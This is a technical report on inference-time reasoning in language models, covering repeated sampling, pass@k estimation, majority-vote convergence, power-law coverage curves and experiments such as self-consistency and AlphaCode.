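# Inference-time reasoning in large language models: repeated sampling, prompt search, tree search and the evidence on gains

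## Background: what it means to call a fixed model many times

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust during training. A fixed model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Using more computation on each question can still raise its score on hard problems. Whoever runs the model can let it write more, ask it the same question many times, or guide it through a search. Researchers call this practice inference-time reasoning, test-time compute or test-time scaling.

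*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling from test-time learning, in which a system changes its internal state in response to the questions it receives. Scaling uses extra computation to produce an answer but typically leaves the model unchanged. Any gain must therefore come from text that the fixed model could already have written, or from help outside the model, such as a program that tests its answers.

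### How a model writes, and why two samples differ

The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it takes in the question together with everything written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, s. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Each complete response is called a sample, or attempt.

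T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters each draw. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so two runs should give identical text. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that the runs sometimes differ, because numerical precision and the way a server batches its requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

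At temperatures above zero, two samples from the same prompt can differ in an early token. That changes the input to every later step, so the samples can use different methods and reach different answers. Repeated sampling depends on this variation. If the temperature is too low, many samples come out nearly identical and waste compute, a problem that *CarBoN* (2025) describes. The best temperature therefore depends on how many samples will be drawn. For a small code-writing model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 was best for a hundred.

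Temperature may also affect which problems a model can solve. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question from small Qwen3 models at each of twelve temperatures. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the hardest questions that the models solved differed between temperatures, and pooling all the temperatures raised the share of questions solved at least once by 7.3 percentage points. Single cases are weak evidence for this effect. On one question the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9, but a success rate of 2 in 1,024 would give no correct answers in 1,024 samples about one time in seven by chance. Their control experiment is more persuasive. With 13,312 samples at a single temperature, one of the models produced further correct answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and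 classified them as guesses.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on its own partial results. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited this reasoning by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly, but got the correct answer, 9, when it wrote out the steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9).

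"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. A prompt that made the model write a row of dots in place of the steps did about as well as one with no chain of thought, and so did a prompt that put the reasoning after the answer. The gain therefore depended on the content of the steps, at least in the models of 2022, when only those with around 100 billion parameters (weights) benefited. That threshold no longer holds, as Qwen3-4B, with some four billion parameters, has a built-in thinking mode.

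### Three ways to spend more computation

A model's possible responses to a prompt form an enormous tree, in which each branch is a token and each leaf is a finished response. Hariri and colleagues use this tree to divide inference-time methods into three groups: those that extend a single path, those that collect many finished responses and then choose among them, and those that choose among unfinished paths during generation.

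*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to extend a single path, called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and can append the word "Wait", which tends to make the model recheck its work. In *s1* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics exam rose as the software postponed the ending more times, but levelled off at about six postponements, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer also extends a single path.

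Developers now train models for this kind of lengthening. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. Its accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's rewards on reasoning tasks came from rules that matched the final answer or ran the code, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also lists a stage of rejection sampling, in which the partly trained model generated candidate solutions and the developers trained it further on the best of them.

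So a reasoning model already produces longer responses by design. This report is mainly about drawing many complete responses and searching over unfinished ones, which anyone can do with a fixed model, whether or not it is a reasoning model.

Sampling complete responses is simpler than tree search. The attempts are independent and can run in parallel, and a final rule picks the answer to return. Tree search extends several partial solutions, scores them, drops the poor ones and uses the remaining computation on the rest, so it needs a scorer that can evaluate unfinished solutions. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scorers trained on whether final answers were right from scorers trained on the correctness of each step; step-level scorers suit search better but require more human labelling. A good scorer saves computation by dropping hopeless partial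 solutions early. Unlike sampling, however, a search with a bad scorer can discard every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, and further computation will not bring them back.

### Counting successes

We can define the terms with an invented problem, which is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 5 when divided by 7. The answer is 12. Suppose a model answers ten times and gives 19 four times, 17 three times, 12 twice and 47 once.

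Pass@1, the average chance that a single sample is correct, is 0.2 here because two of the ten samples are correct. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. With all ten samples, this problem is covered. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Here it returns 19, which is wrong and has four of the ten votes. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one rated highest by a scorer, which may be another call to the same model. It succeeds here only if the scorer gives its highest rating to one of the two samples with the answer 12.

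A verifier is anything that judges a sample. A short program that carries out the two divisions would reject 17 and 19. It would also accept 47, which leaves the right remainders but is not the smallest number that does. This makes 47 a false positive, a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. A more careful program would also test the smaller numbers and reject 47.

How likely is it that three samples would have covered the problem? One could draw three, look, and repeat, but the ten samples already in hand give a steadier estimate. If N is the number of samples and c the number of correct ones, then

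pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of k that contain no success. With N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 there are 120 possible trios, of which 56 consist entirely of failures, so pass@3 = 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. For a whole benchmark one averages this figure over the problems.

The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased. Any three of ten independent samples are themselves three independent samples, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)³, where p is the model's true chance of success. Averaging over every possible set of three leaves that expectation unchanged. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 directly gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, but Chen and colleagues showed that this method's estimates are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing the three samples with replacement, so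 the same attempt can be drawn more than once.

Coverage measures whether at least one sample is correct, but a user can submit only one answer. The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the answers a system returns. Hariri and colleagues measured it on 120 questions from four mathematics contests, with 80 samples per question. Their best single-answer model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 75.56%. Majority vote raised this to 78.33%, while coverage reached 91.67%, a gap of 13 points. The gap can be this large because voting returns the most common answer, while coverage needs only one correct sample.

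### What an attempt costs

Studies measure the extra effort in at least five units, and a method that looks cheap in one can look expensive in another.

The crudest unit is the call, one request to the model. Calls differ widely in length, and a single attempt may contain many of them. When a model repairs software, for example, one attempt is a sequence of reading files, editing and running commands. Choosing an answer also takes calls. If a rule compares every pair of candidates, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

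Counting tokens deals with the difference in length, but tokens are not all equally expensive. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate the arithmetic as follows:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and context length is the number of tokens that precede it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, generating the thirty-thousandth token takes nearly twice as many operations as generating the thousandth. One response of 30,000 tokens therefore takes nearly 50% more operations than thirty responses of 1,000. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) argues for the same reason against treating a long run of self-revisions and a batch of separate samples as equal because their token counts match.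 Drawing several samples from one prompt also saves computation, since the model needs to process the prompt only once.

The price per token can be a misleading guide to what a user pays. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts every call toward the budget, including the calls that choose an answer. On its 60 competition-mathematics problems, a single answer from GLM-5 cost an average of $0.175 at $3.20 per million output tokens, and 65% of the answers were right. A single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $0.103 at $20 per million, and 95% were right. GLM-5 evidently wrote about ten times as many tokens per answer.

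Generating several responses in parallel adds little waiting time on a lightly loaded machine. To produce a token, the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the weights are fetched, the hardware can add a token to sixteen responses almost as quickly as to one. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared one long response with a vote over parallel samples, using a 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. At similar accuracy, the long response used one-ninth as many tokens, but the parallel samples finished 1.6 times faster. When enough responses are in progress, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra samples increase waiting time too.

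### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of problems with a way of grading the answers, and the type of grader matters a great deal for repeated sampling. An answer key can score a system afterwards, but it can't help with a new problem, which has no key. A proof checker or a test suite can also grade answers to new problems if someone has stated the theorem formally or written the tests.

Four benchmarks that recur in this literature have only an answer key for grading. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems. MATH is harder, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 high-school competition problems from it. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, gives strong high-school students 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. GPQA tests physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level, and its widely used Diamond subset has 198 questions.

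Answers to the others can be checked automatically. HumanEval has 164 problems, each requiring a short Python function that is run against an average of 7.7 tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version, HumanEval+, with about 764 additional tests per problem. CodeContests takes its problems from programming competitions and checks a program's output on hidden inputs. SWE-bench Lite consists of real bugs and requests from software projects on GitHub, which a model must resolve by editing one file so that the project's tests pass. MiniF2F contains mathematics problems written in formal languages such as Lean, whose proof checker accepts or rejects every step. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, as in (7 − 8/8) × 4, and a few lines of code can check the result.

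Several of these benchmarks are no longer useful for distinguishing strong models. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that this was true of GSM8K and MATH, with o1 scoring 94.8% on MATH. AIME and HumanEval must be close to the same point, because models now do well on harder problems. Besides the 95% for Opus 5.5, Yang and colleagues report that the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 competitive-programming problems at the first attempt. Older scores on GPQA, MiniF2F, SWE-bench Lite and the Game of 24 also come from models far weaker than today's. Extra attempts can add little on a nearly solved benchmark, so many experiments on sampling use weak or old models. Small benchmarks are also a difficulty, since a gain of 6.7 percentage points on a 30-problem AIME means two more problems solved.

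### Where a gain can come from

Three changes could produce the right answer to the remainder problem. First, the model might reason better, so that six samples in ten give 12, up from two in ten. Pass@1 then rises, and the vote is also correct. Second, the model might reason no better but get more attempts. At a success rate of 0.2, the chance of at least one correct answer is 20% with one sample and 89% with ten, although each sample is no better than before. Third, a checker might recognise the correct answer. Given the same ten samples, a program that checks each answer correctly returns 12, whereas the vote returned 19.

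Yang and colleagues combine the last two in one equation, in which final accuracy is coverage multiplied by conversion. Conversion is how often the system returns a correct answer when it has generated one. Better reasoning can raise both factors, so we can't tell from a higher final score alone which of the three produced it.

The figures that OpenAI published for the 2024 AIME illustrate all three. GPT-4o, an earlier model without the long chain of thought, had a pass@1 of 9.3% and scored 13.4% with a vote over 64 samples. o1 scored 74% with a single sample, 83% with a vote over 64, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000. Most of the gain from 9% to 93% therefore came from changing the model, with only one sample per problem. The last ten points are harder to attribute, because the number of samples and the method of choosing changed together. Even the jump to 74% may partly come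 from repeated attempts, since OpenAI describes o1 as trying a different approach when the current one fails, and the benchmark counts all of those attempts as one sample.

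## Theory: what probability predicts for repeated attempts

Suppose a fixed model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage after k samples = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 5 samples when p = 0.5, 299 when p = 0.01 and almost 30,000 when p = 0.0001.

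The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that no attempt influences another. Separate samples from one prompt at one temperature meet both conditions, because the software draws each response afresh. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the assumption rules out methods in which the model reflects on an earlier answer or repairs its code after it fails. Turning coverage into correct final answers also requires an accurate checker.

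The mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark strongly affects the curve. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p = 0.5 for half the problems and p = 0.01 for the other half. Its pass@1 is 0.255, the same as on a benchmark where every problem has p = 0.255.

| Samples per problem | Coverage of the p = 0.5 half | Coverage of the p = 0.01 half | Coverage of the mixed benchmark | Coverage if every p = 0.255 |
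|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten samples cover about 0.55 of the mixed benchmark and about 0.95 of the uniform one. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy problems, so further gains come from the hard half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread of difficulty lowers coverage from repeated sampling when the average p is the same. The chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal problems is higher than its value at the average p. Pass@1 alone therefore can't predict coverage.

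### From exponential gains to a power law

Real benchmarks contain a whole range of difficulties. When Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, the negative logarithm of coverage often fell roughly as a power of k:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Under this law, every tenfold increase in samples then divides that share by the same factor. This decline is far slower than the exponential decline on a single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

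Their explanation is the number of very hard problems. After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The share with p below 1/k is then (C/b) × k^(−b), which is already a power law. For the exact constant, one replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is accurate for small p, and substitutes z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does:

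unsolved share ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten samples and 1% after a hundred. When b is below 1, more problems have p near 0 and the unsolved share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions coverage follows a power law only if the benchmark's distribution of p has a tail of this form.

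*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had reached the same law by assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that a perfect checker picks out any success. Fitting this model to the curves from Brown and colleagues gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the number of samples needed by about seven.

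Schaeffer and colleagues examined the logs for seven small Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the single-attempt success rates had the long tail near zero that the theory requires. An exception in separate experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) also supports the explanation. Attackers succeeded with every prompt against Llama 3 8B within their sampling budget. Without a tail of nearly impossible prompts, the success rate rose faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states the corresponding theorem for benchmarks where the density of problems vanishes quickly enough near p = 0.

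Levi also tried a different explanation, in which all problems are equally hard but later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. With enough samples, it also fits the published curves well, so a benchmark's coverage curve can't show which explanation is right. The exponential curves for single problems are weaker evidence than they look, because the standard estimator computes them from a problem's total count of successes, and this makes them nearly exponential whether or not the attempts depend on one another. Better evidence from Bay and Yearick favors differences in difficulty. They compared five separate sessions of the same model on the same problems. Success rates varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise, and the estimated correlation between attempts at a given problem was 0.0007.

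It is not known why benchmarks have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to striking patterns such as power laws. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. The power law also can't hold indefinitely on a finite benchmark. Once k is well above 1/p for the hardest solvable problem, the failure rate on solvable problems falls exponentially again, and if the model can never solve some problems, coverage stays below 100%. Sampling is a poor way to tell whether a problem is unsolvable or just very hard, since 10,000 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 0.0003.

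These complications make coverage difficult to forecast. Kazdan and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to coverage on logarithmic axes gives poor predictions of coverage at large sample counts. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the power law may not yet hold at small k. Their method fits a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and uses more of the sampling budget on problems that look hard. With 10,000 samples in total, it came much closer than earlier methods to the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

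The same mathematics applies to any process that sometimes succeeds, whether or not it involves reasoning. Levi trained a small image model to reconstruct pictures of clothing it had already seen, and counted an attempt as a success if the error was below a threshold. The model's coverage followed the predicted kind of curve. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has p = 0.001 and covers 63% of the problems with a thousand attempts. A success rate of 0.01 might come from a sound argument that the model rarely finds or from lucky guesses, and the only way to tell is to read the samples.

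### Why a vote converges to the modal answer

Without a checker, a system usually picks an answer by majority vote. Suppose the model gives each possible answer with a fixed probability. The modal answer is the most likely one, and γ is the difference between its probability and that of the second most likely answer. If γ > 0, the vote almost always returns the modal answer given enough samples.

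Compare the modal answer with one rival. Score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 if it gives anything else. The rival can draw level or win only if the K scores add up to zero or less, but their expected total is at least Kγ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, says that this happens with probability at most exp(−Kγ²/2). If there are m possible answers, the modal answer has m − 1 rivals, and adding up their chances gives

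chance that the vote returns the modal answer ≥ 1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

which tends to 1 as K grows. This version of the proof comes from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). It assumes independent samples, fixed probabilities and a single likeliest answer. Nothing in it depends on which answer is correct. More votes therefore push accuracy on a problem towards 1 if the modal answer is right, and towards 0 if it is wrong.

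In the remainder problem from the previous section, suppose the ten samples match the model's long-run answer frequencies: 19 with probability 0.4, 17 with 0.3, the correct answer 12 with 0.2, and 47 with 0.1. The lead of 19 over 17 is 0.1, so the formula guarantees that a vote over 820 samples returns 19 at least 95% of the time. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 190 samples are enough. Coverage passes 99.9% at 31 samples. As more samples are drawn, it becomes nearly certain that they include the correct answer and that the vote still returns 19.

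The result predates Bay and Yearick. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with enough samples, a vote gets a question wrong if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Later that year, *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proved that voting accuracy on a benchmark converges exponentially fast to the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling.

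If four samples in ten are correct, the vote succeeds when the six wrong answers are all different and fails when they are all the same. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) therefore warn in *Which Answers Agree?* that a log recording only whether each sample was right is generally not enough to work out how well voting would have done.

Agreement among the samples also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the winning answer's share of the votes converges to the probability of the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. With few samples, the winning share is on average higher than this probability, because chance agreement inflates it.

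A scorer can change which answer wins. Wu and colleagues extend their theorem to a weighted vote, in which each sample counts in proportion to its score. In the long run, the answer with the largest product of probability and average score wins. In the remainder problem, if samples with the answer 12 score 0.9 on average and all others score 0.3, then 12 wins by 0.18 to 0.12. If samples with the answer 12 averaged only 0.5, it would lose by 0.10 to 0.12. Wu and colleagues suggest informally that a scorer only has to be better than random to raise the limit, but on this problem it has to rate the right answer more than twice as highly as the most popular wrong one.

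### When more votes lower a benchmark score

On a benchmark, the problems that voting helps and the problems it harms change at different speeds. The simplest case has two possible answers per question. If a sample is right with probability q, then going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a correct result by

C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains that adding two votes can change a majority only if it was decided by one vote. On average, the two votes raise accuracy if q, the probability that a single vote is correct, is above one half, and lower it if q is below. The effect of further votes shrinks fastest when q is far from one half, so accuracy levels off sooner on those questions than on ones where q is close to one half.

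Suppose half the questions have q = 0.8 and half have q = 0.4. Accuracy is 60.0% with one vote, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five. It then declines, because most of the gain on the easier questions has already been made while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. It is about 51% at 101 votes and approaches 50% as votes are added. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes in such a two-part benchmark gives 5.4 here. However, their theorem about which mixes rise and then fall predicts steady improvement for this one. The theorem's inequality for the share of easy questions appears to be reversed.

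Liu shows that benchmarks with the same single-vote accuracy of 75% can produce voting curves that stay flat, fall, rise, or change direction. The curve can reverse infinitely many times, although its total movement never exceeds 50 percentage points. A companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026), derives a test that needs only two graded samples per question. With two possible answers, three votes are certain to beat one on average if pairs with exactly one correct sample are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The paper also reports a model that was less accurate than another on single samples but more accurate after voting, which matters for comparing prompts at equal cost.

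Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its expected accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The theory accounts for both results. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one where the right answer is the most common at 40%. Large gains on a minority of questions therefore outweighed smaller losses on the majority. High agreement among samples was a poor guide to which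 questions gained from voting. Among the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the vote was correct only 52.5% of the time.

### How precisely samples measure a score

Researchers also use repeated samples to estimate a model's average accuracy. This use has its own limit, which affects the precision of the estimate but not how high coverage can go.

Pick a problem at random from a large pool and draw n samples. Let s be the average success rate across the pool, and let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same problem:

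ρ = variance of p across problems / [s(1 − s)]

The samples can be independent for any given problem and still have a positive ρ, because two attempts at an easy problem both tend to succeed and two attempts at a hard one both tend to fail. The variance of the number of correct samples is a sum of n variances, each s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρs(1 − s). That makes it 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for samples from n different problems. Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect, and use it when interviewing several people from one household. Dividing by it gives the effective number of samples:

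n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. In the earlier benchmark with p = 0.5 and p = 0.01, ρ is 0.316, so ten samples of one problem are equivalent to 2.6 independent observations, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.2. Over the same range, coverage rises from 0.55 to practically 1. Extra samples can therefore increase coverage even when they add almost nothing to the precision of the average.

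The limit applies only if the questions are a sample from a larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a benchmark score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Extra samples shrink only the second part. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, six samples per question remove five-ninths of the variance, and no number of samples can remove more than two-thirds. Someone who cares only about one fixed list of questions can ignore the first part, so extra samples keep improving the estimate.

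### Bay and Yearick's check on released logs

Bay and Yearick combine coverage, voting and precision, and test the predictions on samples published by other researchers. Four of their cases use the 10,000 samples per problem from Brown and colleagues. The fifth uses a Hugging Face release with 256 samples for each MATH-500 problem, generated by a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model at a temperature of 0.8. The five-session comparison came from these Hugging Face samples.

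| Benchmark and model | Samples per problem | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Coverage | ρ across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.27 | not measured | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 0.48 | not measured | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | about 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

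They give no voting results for MATH because their software could not reliably compare answers written as formulas. The values of ρ imply that 10,000 samples of one problem give about as much information about a model's average accuracy as one sample from each of two different problems. Adding problems is therefore a better way to make the score more precise than taking more samples of each problem.

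In the MATH-500 row, the model's chance of success on a single attempt stays at about 0.27 throughout. Voting raises accuracy to 0.45 without outside help and levels off by about 64 samples. Reaching 0.88 would take a checker that recognises the right answer whenever it appears. Bay and Yearick assume that the checker is accurate, and one that accepts wrong solutions would hold accuracy to a lower level.

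Voting did as well as it did because the model's errors were spread over different answers. The correct answer had a majority of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where it was the most common answer but fell short of a majority. A theory that treats all wrong answers as the same would have predicted a limit of 20% on voting accuracy.

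These data support the modal ceiling better than the warning in the paper's title. On MATH-500, the average voting score levelled off but did not fall. More sampling must eventually hurt voting on any single problem where the modal answer is wrong and the right answer is possible, but the benchmark average can still rise or hold steady. The models are also old and small. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Hariri and colleagues tested had a gap of 13 points between voting and coverage, compared with 43 here, though on different problems.

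Bay and Yearick's advice on when to stop voting also goes further than the proof. They recommend a number of samples on the order of the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Its median on MATH-500 was about 13. But the number of votes needed grows with 1/γ², where γ is the modal answer's lead, so the advice may work well for a typical problem but can fail badly when the top two answers are close. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is 2, yet it takes about 6,800 votes for the first to win 95% of the time.

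The modal ceiling is also specific to one model with one prompt at one temperature. Changing the prompt or temperature changes the probabilities of the answers and can make a different answer the most common. Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread the answers more widely will raise the level at which voting stops improving. They specify an experiment to test this, with at least 200 problems and 256 samples per setting, but leave it for later work. The theorem doesn't imply their prediction, since spreading out the answers can take votes from the right answer as easily as from the wrong ones.

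## Experiments that raise the number of samples

In March 2022, one research group tested repeated sampling by drawing 40 samples per question and taking a vote, while another generated up to a million programs per problem and ran them.

### Votes and million-sample searches in 2022

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over chains of thought. On GSM8K, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a late version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained fewer percentage points. LaMDA (137 billion parameters) rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2 (20 billion) from 4.1% to 7.3%. This fits the theory of voting, since a weak model's most common answer is less often the right one.

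The gain depended on how the responses were generated as well as on their number. Wang and colleagues reordered the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, took one temperature-zero response to each version and held a vote, which reached only 19.2% accuracy. Sampling from a single prompt produced more varied reasoning and was much more accurate. Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten samples.

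The baseline was a single response at temperature zero, which can be more accurate than an average sample. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% at temperature zero but 19.7% with one random sample. The gains over pass@1, the usual baseline in later work, may therefore be larger than the reported gains.

Voting on final answers doesn't work for programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for programming contests that compares programs by their outputs instead. AlphaCode generated half its samples in Python and half in C++, with random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt to add variety. It then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of the samples. Tens of thousands could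 still remain, so a second model generated new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups, which amounts to a vote on what the programs do.

With a 41-billion-parameter model, AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. The first two tenfold increases each added about five points, and the last added 2.4. The grouping step helped more as the number of samples grew. For a one-billion-parameter model, it made no real difference at a thousand samples but raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million.

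AlphaCode selected its submissions without access to the hidden tests, so these scores were achievable in a real contest. In simulated contests with ten submissions per problem, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants. Removing the submission limit improved this to 48.8%, but the average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. Part of the improvement came from using the contest judge's verdicts to decide when to stop submitting.

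### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose with the number of samples on all five benchmarks they tested. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on subsets of 128 to 140 problems each from GSM8K, MATH, MiniF2F and CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues. GPT-4o scored higher than these models when each had one attempt, but they all surpassed its single-attempt score when given enough attempts.

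Further runs on MATH and CodeContests used smaller and older models, including the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Model | Samples per problem | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
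| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |

One likely reason the two Pythia rows differ is that many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a very weak model can reach some of them in 10,000 tries without a valid argument. A CodeContests problem requires an entire working program, which is much harder to produce by luck, and no Pythia model produced one. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia was trained on too little code, which may also be true.

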